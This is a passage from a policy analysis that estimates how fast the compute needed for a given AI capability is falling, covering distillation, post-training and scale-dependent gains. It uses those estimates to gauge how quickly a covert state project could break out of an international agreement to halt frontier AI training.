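| 20 | 8.6× | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January – September 2025 |
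| 40 | 16× | 6 | January – September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February – September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August – September 2025 |
| 60 | 5.7× | 2 | August – September 2025 |

At the median, the compute requirement falls 16-fold a year, halving every three months. Scher also took an average of the slopes that gave more weight to levels with better data and excluded scores of 50 and above. This gave 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60, with the requirement halving every two months. The highest estimate that Barnett cites is the same, 60-fold a year.

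The weighted average depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without it, the average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. That row begins with Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher points out that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. But even without Grok 3, the row shows a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year, so one wasteful model does not explain the steep rate.

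As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8×10^23, eleven times less, yet scored higher. At a sixtyfold yearly rate, an elevenfold saving would take 7.1 months. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering. It produced about seven times as much text on the same tests and, by Scher's figures, cost about ten times as much to run. Before post-training, the two models were about equally capable. So part of the newer model's advantage came from the compute it used to answer, which the comparison leaves out.

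Scher thinks this omission matters little for dangerous uses, because running a model on one task usually costs little compared with a determined attacker's budget. That is plausible for a criminal who wants a single working cyberattack. It is less clear for a covert project that wants thousands of copies of a model to do research, since running them would take up hidden chips that the project also needs for training.

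Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho and Denain's co-authors, objected that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. In his view, both developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with large amounts of compute, so anyone could catch up with these models using much less. He wanted separate figures for catching up with such models and with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also argued that a method could not be reliable if its results ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year depending on the level and the filter.

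Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models had been wrong, but he still thought it significant that removing so few points lowered the average that much, and he preferred the median for this reason. He also agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher did not offer either the median or the weighted average as his own forecast. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 200-fold.

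By the end of their exchange, Scher and Shah disagreed mostly about how much the method could show, and their forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted about 3×10^23, a thirteenth as much, with an 80 percent interval of 6×10^22 to 10^24, and said the score would probably overstate real progress. His whole interval lies inside Scher's, so most outcomes would have fitted both forecasts.

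That date has passed, but a new reading of the index might not settle which forecast was better. Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change, and a score of 65 on different tests would not mean the same thing. A fair check would run the 2025 tests on low-compute models from 2026, and it would need a good estimate of each model's training compute.

### Errors that the estimates share

Errors in training compute affect nearly every estimate. Outsiders usually work out the compute from a model's size and its amount of training data. If they don't know those, they use the number of chips and the length of training, and guess what share of the chips' top speed the developer achieved. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30 percent. If such a guess is wrong by a factor of two, a seven-year trend changes by only about 10 percent a year, but a one-year trend changes by a factor of two. The error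 is much larger when a one-month change is converted to a yearly rate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

The direct method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute estimates are too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year, partly because the database contained figures for two models that he later found to be wrong.

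Benchmark scores can also rise faster than ability. Developers train their models to do well on well-known tests, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Newer tests also tend to favour newer models. The index Scher used includes tasks in which a model operates software by itself, which few developers trained for in 2023, so older models look weak on it and small recent models overtake them easily. Scher replies that people care about the tasks that matter today. But a covert project needs a model with a particular dangerous ability, and a high score would not help if the model lacked that ability. Epoch AI's review argues that this should lower the estimates only slightly, since models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

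Post-training can make these estimates too low or too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out its gains, so they probably underestimate how fast the compute requirement falls for a violator who can use any method. Scher compared models' scores after post-training but mostly counted only pre-training compute. He thinks post-training added less than a tenth to the compute of most models in his data, although he names Grok 4 as an exception. If developers shift more compute to post-training and researchers don't count it, they will overestimate how fast the requirement is falling.

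There is little direct evidence of how fast post-training has become more efficient. Anthropic has estimated a threefold gain each year but has not explained the figure. If that were right and it multiplied with a threefold annual gain in pre-training, the total gain would be ninefold a year. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, the first models trained to reason at length gave a one-time gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Too few developers publish their post-training compute for anyone to know how often such gains recur.

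*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further problem with the statistical studies. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and the quality of a laboratory's algorithms affects how much compute and data it chooses to use.

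Whitfill simplifies the equation by ignoring model size. In logarithms it becomes

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − γ × years − β × q,

where q is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. The yearly rate of progress is γ / β, because that is how fast the data can shrink while the loss stays the same. Nobody can observe q, so the statistical fit leaves it out. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit credits the data with gains that really came from the algorithms. The estimate of β then comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If the best laboratories can afford to use less data because their algorithms are good, the error goes the other way.

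Whitfill gives reasons why the estimated rate could be too low or too high, and does not claim to know which it is. In his simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent when data and quality had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. He advises against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

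Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues may have greatly underestimated β. They estimated about 0.04, but experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and change only the amount of data give about 0.37. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small would overstate the rate ninefold. Because the rate is an exponent, correcting it would turn a threefold yearly fall in the compute requirement into a 1.13-fold fall, and the halving time would go from 7.6 months to more than five years. A violator in the worked example would then gain nothing by waiting.

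Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. The work on the combined capability scale is some evidence against so large an error. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the effect of compute within families of models that shared a recipe, which should remove much of the bias, and still found that the compute requirement fell fourfold to twentyfold a year. But each family had four models, so that evidence is weak too. Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers themselves assign the compute or the algorithms.

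### The combined estimate and its effect on breakout time

Several estimates have the compute requirement falling three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three of them, with halving times of six to eight months. Epoch AI's figure covers pre-training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. The third figure comes from the falling price of running models. Because the three figures measure different things, their agreement is weaker support for the rate than it appears.

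The 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher figure. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study of language models, thinks the compute requirement is likely falling several-fold a year, because quite different methods and individual comparisons both point to that. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a twofold to fivefold fall a year. But the error bars on the published estimates collected in the review range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and later data widened the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The author also concedes that Whitfill's criticism might be devastating for that study.

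Counting post-training, the author's best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This is one person's judgement, which the author says might shift from day to day. The author also gives a reason to doubt this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate implies that the newer model's methods are about a million times more efficient. The designs of the two models do not differ nearly enough to explain that. Better data probably accounts for much of the rest, and some gains may appear only in very large training runs.

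The table applies the simple breakout formula, with each central estimate, to an agreement whose breakout time is twelve months at signing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall (range) | Breakout time after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 7.1 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 4.8 months |
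| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 4.5 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models on a combined scale | 6× (1–50×) | 2 months |
| Epoch AI's review | Judgement from all estimates | 10× (2–50×) | 37 days |
| Scher, median | Most economical language models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 23 days |
| Scher, weighted average | The same models | 57× | 6 days |

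Studies with newer data have higher central estimates, but they also differ from earlier studies in the kind of model, the measure of ability and the treatment of post-training. Each of these changes can raise the measured rate, so the higher estimates do not show that progress has sped up.

If the compute requirement falls twofold a year, the slow end of the review's interval, a breakout time of twelve months shrinks to six after one year. If it falls fiftyfold, the fast end, the breakout time shrinks to about a week. A real run would probably take longer than a week, because some of the training time doesn't shrink with efficiency. But even at tenfold a year, the breakout time shrinks to 37 days, far less than the six months or more that the other parties might need. The interval covers only 80 percent of the author's probability, so the breakout time could also be shorter than a week.

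If the other parties need six months to detect a violation and respond, they have enough warning until the required compute has halved. Halving takes a year at the slow end of the interval, 3.6 months at the best guess and about nine weeks at the fast end.

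## Matching a known capability and reaching a new one

Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls cover two different quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to reaching capabilities that no model has yet. Researchers often call both "algorithmic progress", but a covert project that copies a rival's existing model faces a different task from one that tries to build a stronger model than anyone has.

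### Observing catch-up and inferring frontier progress

Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly. Hernandez and Brown measured it for AlexNet, and Scher measured it for recent language models, finding that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by a median of 16-fold a year.

Suppose a company trains a model with newer methods and ten times GPT-4's compute. To measure how much the newer methods contributed to this frontier progress, researchers would have to know what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with the same compute. Epoch AI notes in its review of the estimates that records of existing models don't contain the answer, because nobody trained a model with GPT-4's methods and that much compute. If somebody had, later models that performed as well would be matching a known capability rather than reaching a new one.

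The usual substitute is to compare models of different sizes that share a recipe and extend the trend to larger sizes, as Ho and colleagues did with the Llama families. On their combined scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, even if training compute had stayed fixed. Better algorithms and data could therefore account for anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the improvement at the frontier.

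Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly fall in required compute excludes models they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. They wanted to know what the final training run contributes, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute that went into the stronger model. Including the distilled models changed the estimate only slightly, to about fivefold. This is only weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because companies seldom disclose it. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of its day, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

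Scher saw no reason to exclude distilled models, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. For an agreement, whether to include them depends on whether the violator has a stronger model to learn from. If it has none, a rate that includes distillation overstates its progress.

### Why catching up can take less compute

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from each position in a text only which token (a word or a piece of one) came next. In distillation, a large "teacher" model first assigns a probability to every token that could have come next at each position, and a smaller "student" model learns to match those probabilities. The student therefore also learns which other tokens were plausible, so it needs less text to reach the same ability.

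Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) published complete compute figures for this method in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*. Their teacher was Apertus-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 3.7×10^23 FLOP. They ran it over 1.7 trillion tokens and stored its 256 highest next-token probabilities at each position. They then trained three students, with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights.

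Producing the teacher's outputs took 1.4×10^22 FLOP and training the largest student took 2.0×10^22, for a total of 9 percent of the teacher's own training compute. That student averaged 61.5 on six language tests, against 65.0 for the teacher. SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size trained without this teacher, scored 60.9 after 9.9×10^22 FLOP. Distillation used about a third as much compute as that, or a fifth if the teacher's outputs already existed. Part of the saving may have come from the text, because the students were trained only on the most carefully filtered part of the teacher's data.

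DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), took 3 percent as much compute to train as BERT, counting only the student model. Distillation also uses compute to train the teacher and to run it to produce its outputs, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

The compute used to train a teacher model counts toward a developer's total unless someone else has already trained the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) found that distillation outperforms ordinary pre-training if a teacher already exists, up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. If a developer wants only one student and has to train the teacher too, ordinary pre-training is better. A violator without access to a strong model therefore cannot save compute by training its own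 teacher.

Distillation does not always save compute, even when a teacher model is already available. Running a large teacher over a large body of text takes a lot of compute, more than training the student does in the compute analysis of *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). In the small experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students always needed less data than in ordinary training, but two of the three teacher-student pairings needed more total compute.

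Developers also use a looser form of distillation, in which the student trains on text written by a stronger model. Collecting this synthetic data requires no access to the teacher's internal probabilities, so a customer of a commercial model can do it. Generating such text with GPT-4o to train Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

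Distillation can require little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its reasoning model R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
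| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student lost little of its teacher's score on MATH but more than half of it on the other two tests. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude, but the compute for a given GPQA score only several-fold. Epoch AI's author guesses that a developer who wants to keep a broad range of abilities can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept them all. A violator that wants one narrow ability could save much more compute.

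Knowing that a goal is reachable also helps followers, because they can focus on an approach they know will work. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built an imitation, RoseTTAFold, from only a general outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and probably used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4×10^25. The followers still had to run their own experiments, and companies such as MiniMax use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

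### Starting from existing weights

A violator that holds the weights of a strong model doesn't have to repeat the training that produced them. Let w be the compute that today's methods would need to reproduce the starting model, as a share of the compute that the forbidden capability requires. Only the remaining compute is left to do, and the breakout time becomes

T = (1 − w) × T0 × 2^(−t/h).

The breakout time of 38 months in the worked example falls only to 34 months if the starting model accounts for a tenth of the required compute, but to less than eight if it accounts for four fifths. The formula assumes that better methods cut the compute for the starting model and for the target at the same rate, so w stays constant. It also assumes that a developer can continue training the starting model as if training had never stopped, which is optimistic if that model is too small to hold the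 new ability.

The formula underestimates the violator's progress when only post-training remains. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, and Epoch AI guesses that this training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on the GPQA science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems, partly because o1 takes longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

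DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because DeepSeek published more about it. DeepSeek took a finished base model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training and raised the model's AIME score from 10 to 71 percent.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat such reuse as a way around laws that count only the compute used in a new training run. They discuss distillation, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), and model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it.

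### Matching a model that the violator may not have

In the simplest breakout, a state wants a capability that a foreign company's model already has. The catch-up rate applies because the capability already exists and the foreign model's training run gives an upper limit on the compute required. Suppose that run took 5×10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the requirement in the worked example. The violator's 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, at half speed, could repeat it in 116 days. After one year of catch-up progress at Scher's median rate, a 16-fold reduction in compute, they could match the capability in about a week, assuming training has no fixed minimum time that is longer.

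The frontier rate would understate this danger because it applies to training at untried scales, which a violator copying a known result doesn't need. But the historical catch-up rate comes from years when developers could buy access to stronger models and train on those models' outputs. Whether that rate holds during an agreement depends on what stronger models or outputs the violator has kept.

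If the violator has the foreign model's weights, it needs no training and the breakout time is close to zero. If it has only a large store of the model's outputs, it can use them for distillation, and a fivefold saving would cut the 116 days to 23. If it has neither, a rate of algorithmic progress that excludes distilled models fits better. At the sixfold annual rate of Ho and colleagues, the 116 days would shrink to 19 days after a year, rather than to seven days.

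Distillation from a given teacher saves compute once, so in the breakout formula it reduces T0 but does not change the halving time. At a sixfold yearly rate, a fivefold saving equals about 11 months of further progress. An analyst who uses Scher's rate and then also divides by five for distillation counts some of the same gain twice, because many of the models behind that rate may be distilled.

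### Going beyond every existing model

When no model has reached the forbidden capability, the frontier rate applies. Every catch-up estimate starts on the day some model first reached a score, so it cannot give the compute needed before that day. If the worked example's 5×10^27 FLOP is right, a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed cuts the breakout time from 38 months to 193 days after one year. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no fall, which would leave the breakout time at 38 months, to a fiftyfold fall, which would cut it to 23 days.

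Distillation can't provide a capability that no existing model has, because there is no teacher model to learn it from. According to Epoch AI, if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less than that, but it doesn't let a new run of 10^25 FLOP reach higher ones. A violator can still use distillation to reach the existing frontier with less compute, then train further. If the starting model is equivalent to a tenth of the compute required for the new capability, this saves at most a tenth of that compute.

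The saving becomes large only when the strongest existing model is already close to the forbidden capability. An agreement that permits or preserves a model worth four fifths of the compute requirement loses most of its breakout time before any algorithm improves. This supports the argument in *AI breakout time* for capping capability well below the dangerous level, provided that the parties can estimate w. Their estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because it depends on the compute requirement of a model that nobody has built.

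### Training a permitted open model further

A third kind of violator starts from an open-weight model that the agreement allows, so it has only post-training left to do. The catch-up and frontier rates fit this case poorly because both describe the compute for a whole training run. The relevant rate is how fast post-training becomes more efficient, and the main estimate of that is Anthropic's unexplained threefold figure.

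Post-training can take much less compute than training the base model. R1-Zero's post-training took about a fifth of the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP that went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, or 6×10^23 FLOP. That is six times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, a run of that size would take about 14 months on 16 H100s and 17 hours on 10,000. A method that needed a sixth of the compute would bring the run down to the draft's limit, and 16 H100s could then finish it in ten weeks.

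High scores in a mathematics competition are not a forbidden capability, and no published run shows a permitted model gaining one. The risk is that nobody can tell in advance how much later methods will improve an old model. If a pause had permitted anything up to GPT-4o's level before reasoning training became known, it would have permitted a base for something much stronger. Barnett addresses this by counting a system as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that is. His plan allows people to keep using existing models on the premise that none of them meets this definition, and that premise has to hold for every post-training method discovered while the agreement lasts.

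A violator could also train a permitted open model on stored outputs of a forbidden one. Training a model of 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5, takes about 8×10^20 FLOP for one pass through the data, assuming the usual six operations per weight per token. Sixteen H100s would finish in about 14 hours. The run is less than a tenth of the size that would require approval under the MIRI draft, so a limit on training compute would not cover it.

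### Freezing the frontier

Past catch-up depended on training on the outputs of stronger models, which some company released every few months. If an agreement stops everyone from training stronger models, the supply of models to learn from ends. A covert project trying to go beyond the frozen frontier would then have no stronger model to imitate, and would need more compute and more experiments to make progress. On this argument, a freeze slows progress beyond the frontier, and the high catch-up rates of recent years would not apply there.

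The objection is that existing models and their outputs remain, since no state can prove that it has deleted its copies. Barnett points out that frontier training spreads the weights over many chips and that developers save them repeatedly during training. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

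Outputs are also easy to store. At four characters a token, four billion tokens of plain text take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is right. Full probabilities take much more space. Panferov and colleagues needed 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) to store theirs, while the weights of the teacher model that produced them fit in about 18 gigabytes. A violator that has the weights can generate new outputs at any time.

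The objection is convincing for every capability up to the frozen frontier. A violator that kept a teacher model's weights or outputs can match those capabilities with much less compute than the original run used, and a freeze does not remove this advantage. The objection is weaker above the frontier, because a student model that imitates a teacher doesn't learn what the teacher cannot do.

Besides providing outputs to imitate, an old model can supply the tasks and answer checks that reinforcement learning needs. Moonshot used models to generate whole training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading rules. R1-Zero improved by trial and error, without a stronger model to copy. A covert project with frozen models could use them to try to train a better one this way. No published estimate isolates how much compute that would take.

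A freeze on frontier capabilities would therefore reduce the violator's advantage most if it began before the strongest models were widely available. Epoch AI notes that companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave less for others to distill. But a state whose own companies trained those models would still have the weights.

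## Gains that depend on having a lot of compute

In the breakout formula, the required compute falls at a fixed rate, whatever an agreement does to the supply of chips. But better training methods may themselves depend on compute. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and developers may need compute to benefit from a method, because some methods save far more in a large training run than in a small one. If either dependence is strong, a cap on compute also slows the fall in required compute, and the breakout time is longer than the earlier tables suggest.

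### Methods that save more in larger runs

A scale-dependent gain is an efficiency gain that grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much of past progress was scale-dependent. They trained old and new designs to try to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated.

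They first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. The newer activation function, a small calculation inside each layer, reduced the compute needed 1.17-fold, and the newer way of encoding word order reduced it 1.44-fold. If the separate gains from four newer components had multiplied, together they would have reduced compute 3.4-fold, but they reduced it only 1.33-fold.

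The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP.

They fitted a curve of the same form to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a),

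where C is the training compute, 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and A and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. For optimizers (the rules for adjusting the weights) and for the four newer components together, the researchers found hardly any such growth.

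They calculated a second scale-dependent gain without training any models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and little into more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches work about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but by 10^23 the newer one has a nearly tenfold advantage.

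Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contributed 2,700-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold. They attribute 89 percent of the gain to the two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, but the two changes still account for most of it.

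These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The experimental runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, but the researchers extended the curves to about 10^23. Epoch AI objects that the way the gains depend on scale might change over those five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the revised total of 3,360-fold ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also concede that better settings might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes, since few people have studied how to scale it.

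The experiments also leave out improvements in data and post-training. According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

Some evidence suggests that the study understates scale-dependence. It counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that gain keeps growing with compute, though they disagree on its size. One estimates it at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP and the other at twentyfold for 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also thinks that reasoning training probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can strengthen its successes. Nobody has measured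 how that gain changes with compute.

### Finding a method with few chips

Researchers have often needed little compute to discover a method that later saved a lot of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Where the paper described the hardware, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

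The Transformer's inventors used about 4×10^19 FLOP in all, on one machine whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to test. Most of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors only had to run a few training steps to check them. But several needed a lot of hardware for those few steps. For example, researchers tested one method of spreading a model over many chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

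Among the innovations that did need substantial computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year, but computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more on their experiments.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

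Twenty-four of the 36 innovations in the catalogue took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level above which the MIRI draft would require approval for a single run, and none took as much as 10^24. The recent ones took more, with seven of the eight from 2024 using between 6.6×10^22 and 3.9×10^23 FLOP. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for their draft, 16 H100s would need about nine months for the largest of these, while 10,000 hidden chips would need about 11 hours. A cap of 16 chips would therefore have hindered the recent work, but not a covert project of the size that intelligence services might miss.

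The figures probably understate the compute behind each innovation, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. That leaves out failed attempts, earlier work the papers built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or choose problems that need less of it. Barnett also covered only pre-training and only open models, so the figures don't include the methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret.

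The Transformer shows how the findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues fit together. Its inventors found it with a tiny amount of compute, and most of its value came later, when developers trained models thousands of times larger. A small covert project might likewise discover a good method but gain little from it on the models it has enough compute to train. If a new method's advantage grew as the Transformer's did, a project training with 10^24 FLOP would get about one thirty-fifth of the saving of a project training with 10^28.

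If the project aims for one fixed capability, having few chips doesn't protect the agreement in the same way. The method's compute saving at that capability level is the same whether the violator has 1,000 chips or 100,000. However, the smaller project lacks the compute to check beforehand that the method still works at that level. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

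### The 38-month example without scale-dependent gains

Scale-dependence matters for breakout time because it changes which past gains we should expect to continue. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly gain over that baseline is zero. The breakout formula should use gains measured against the best methods known at signing, because the estimate of the required compute already assumes that a violator uses them. Running a known method at a larger scale does not lower that requirement again.

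The table applies this to the 38-month example. The first row uses the usual threefold yearly fall. The last row removes the 89 percent of progress that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the two scale-dependent changes. This assumes that the threefold rate reflects the same mix of improvements as their total for 2012 to 2023, and that nobody discovers another scale-dependent method during the agreement.

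The middle row uses a calculation in Forethought's note. Gundlach and colleagues found a 21,400-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, given the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

| Gains that continue after signing | Yearly fall in required compute | Breakout time after 1 year | After 2 years | Drops below 12 months |
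|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measured gains | 3× | 12.7 months | 4.2 months | month 12.6 |
| Gains at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 20 months | 10.8 months | month 22 |
| Only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.13× | 34 months | 30 months | month 114 |

In the last row, the agreement maintains at least a year's warning for more than nine years, and the violator gains nothing by waiting. At 1.9-fold a year, the violator would still do better to wait about 13 months, and would finish in month 32.

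The last row is probably too optimistic because it leaves out the kind of discovery that mattered most in the past. The required compute might fall slowly for years and then drop suddenly when someone finds another improvement as large as the Transformer. An average rate predicts such a drop poorly, and an agreement that relied on the last row would make no allowance for it.

The middle row is based on a run of 10^18 FLOP, billions of times smaller than the one in the example, and Forethought notes that the doubling time would be different at another fixed amount of compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain also came from the Transformer, without which progress at 10^18 FLOP would have been close to the rate in the last row.

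This correction applies much more to the threefold estimate, which rests on models going back to 2012, than to the faster catch-up rates that Scher measured. It does not lower those rates, because Scher's models date from 2023 onward, when developers had already replaced the LSTM with the Transformer and the Chinchilla study had been public for a year. Distillation, better data and post-training are more likely causes of the gains since then.

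### Whether a cap slows the discovery of better methods

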